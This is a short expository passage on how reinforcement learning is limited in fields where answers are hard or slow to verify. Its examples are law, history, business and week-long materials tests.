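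Learned guidance does not depend entirely on such checks. A base model learns patterns from text about law, history and business as well as mathematics, and it can assign high probability to good answers in those fields without ever receiving a reward. People who work in law, history and business also seldom find out quickly whether they were right. But a machine will have more difficulty going far beyond their judgement when neither it nor its trainers can distinguish a brilliant answer from a plausible one.

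In other fields a reliable test exists but is slow. If a laboratory can test only one new material at a time and each test takes a week, 68 attempts take about 16 months. Reinforcement learning that needs millions of results is then infeasible, unless a simulation can replace most of the experiments. If a model puts a good material among its first five suggestions, the laboratory would find it within five weeks, however many possible materials there are.
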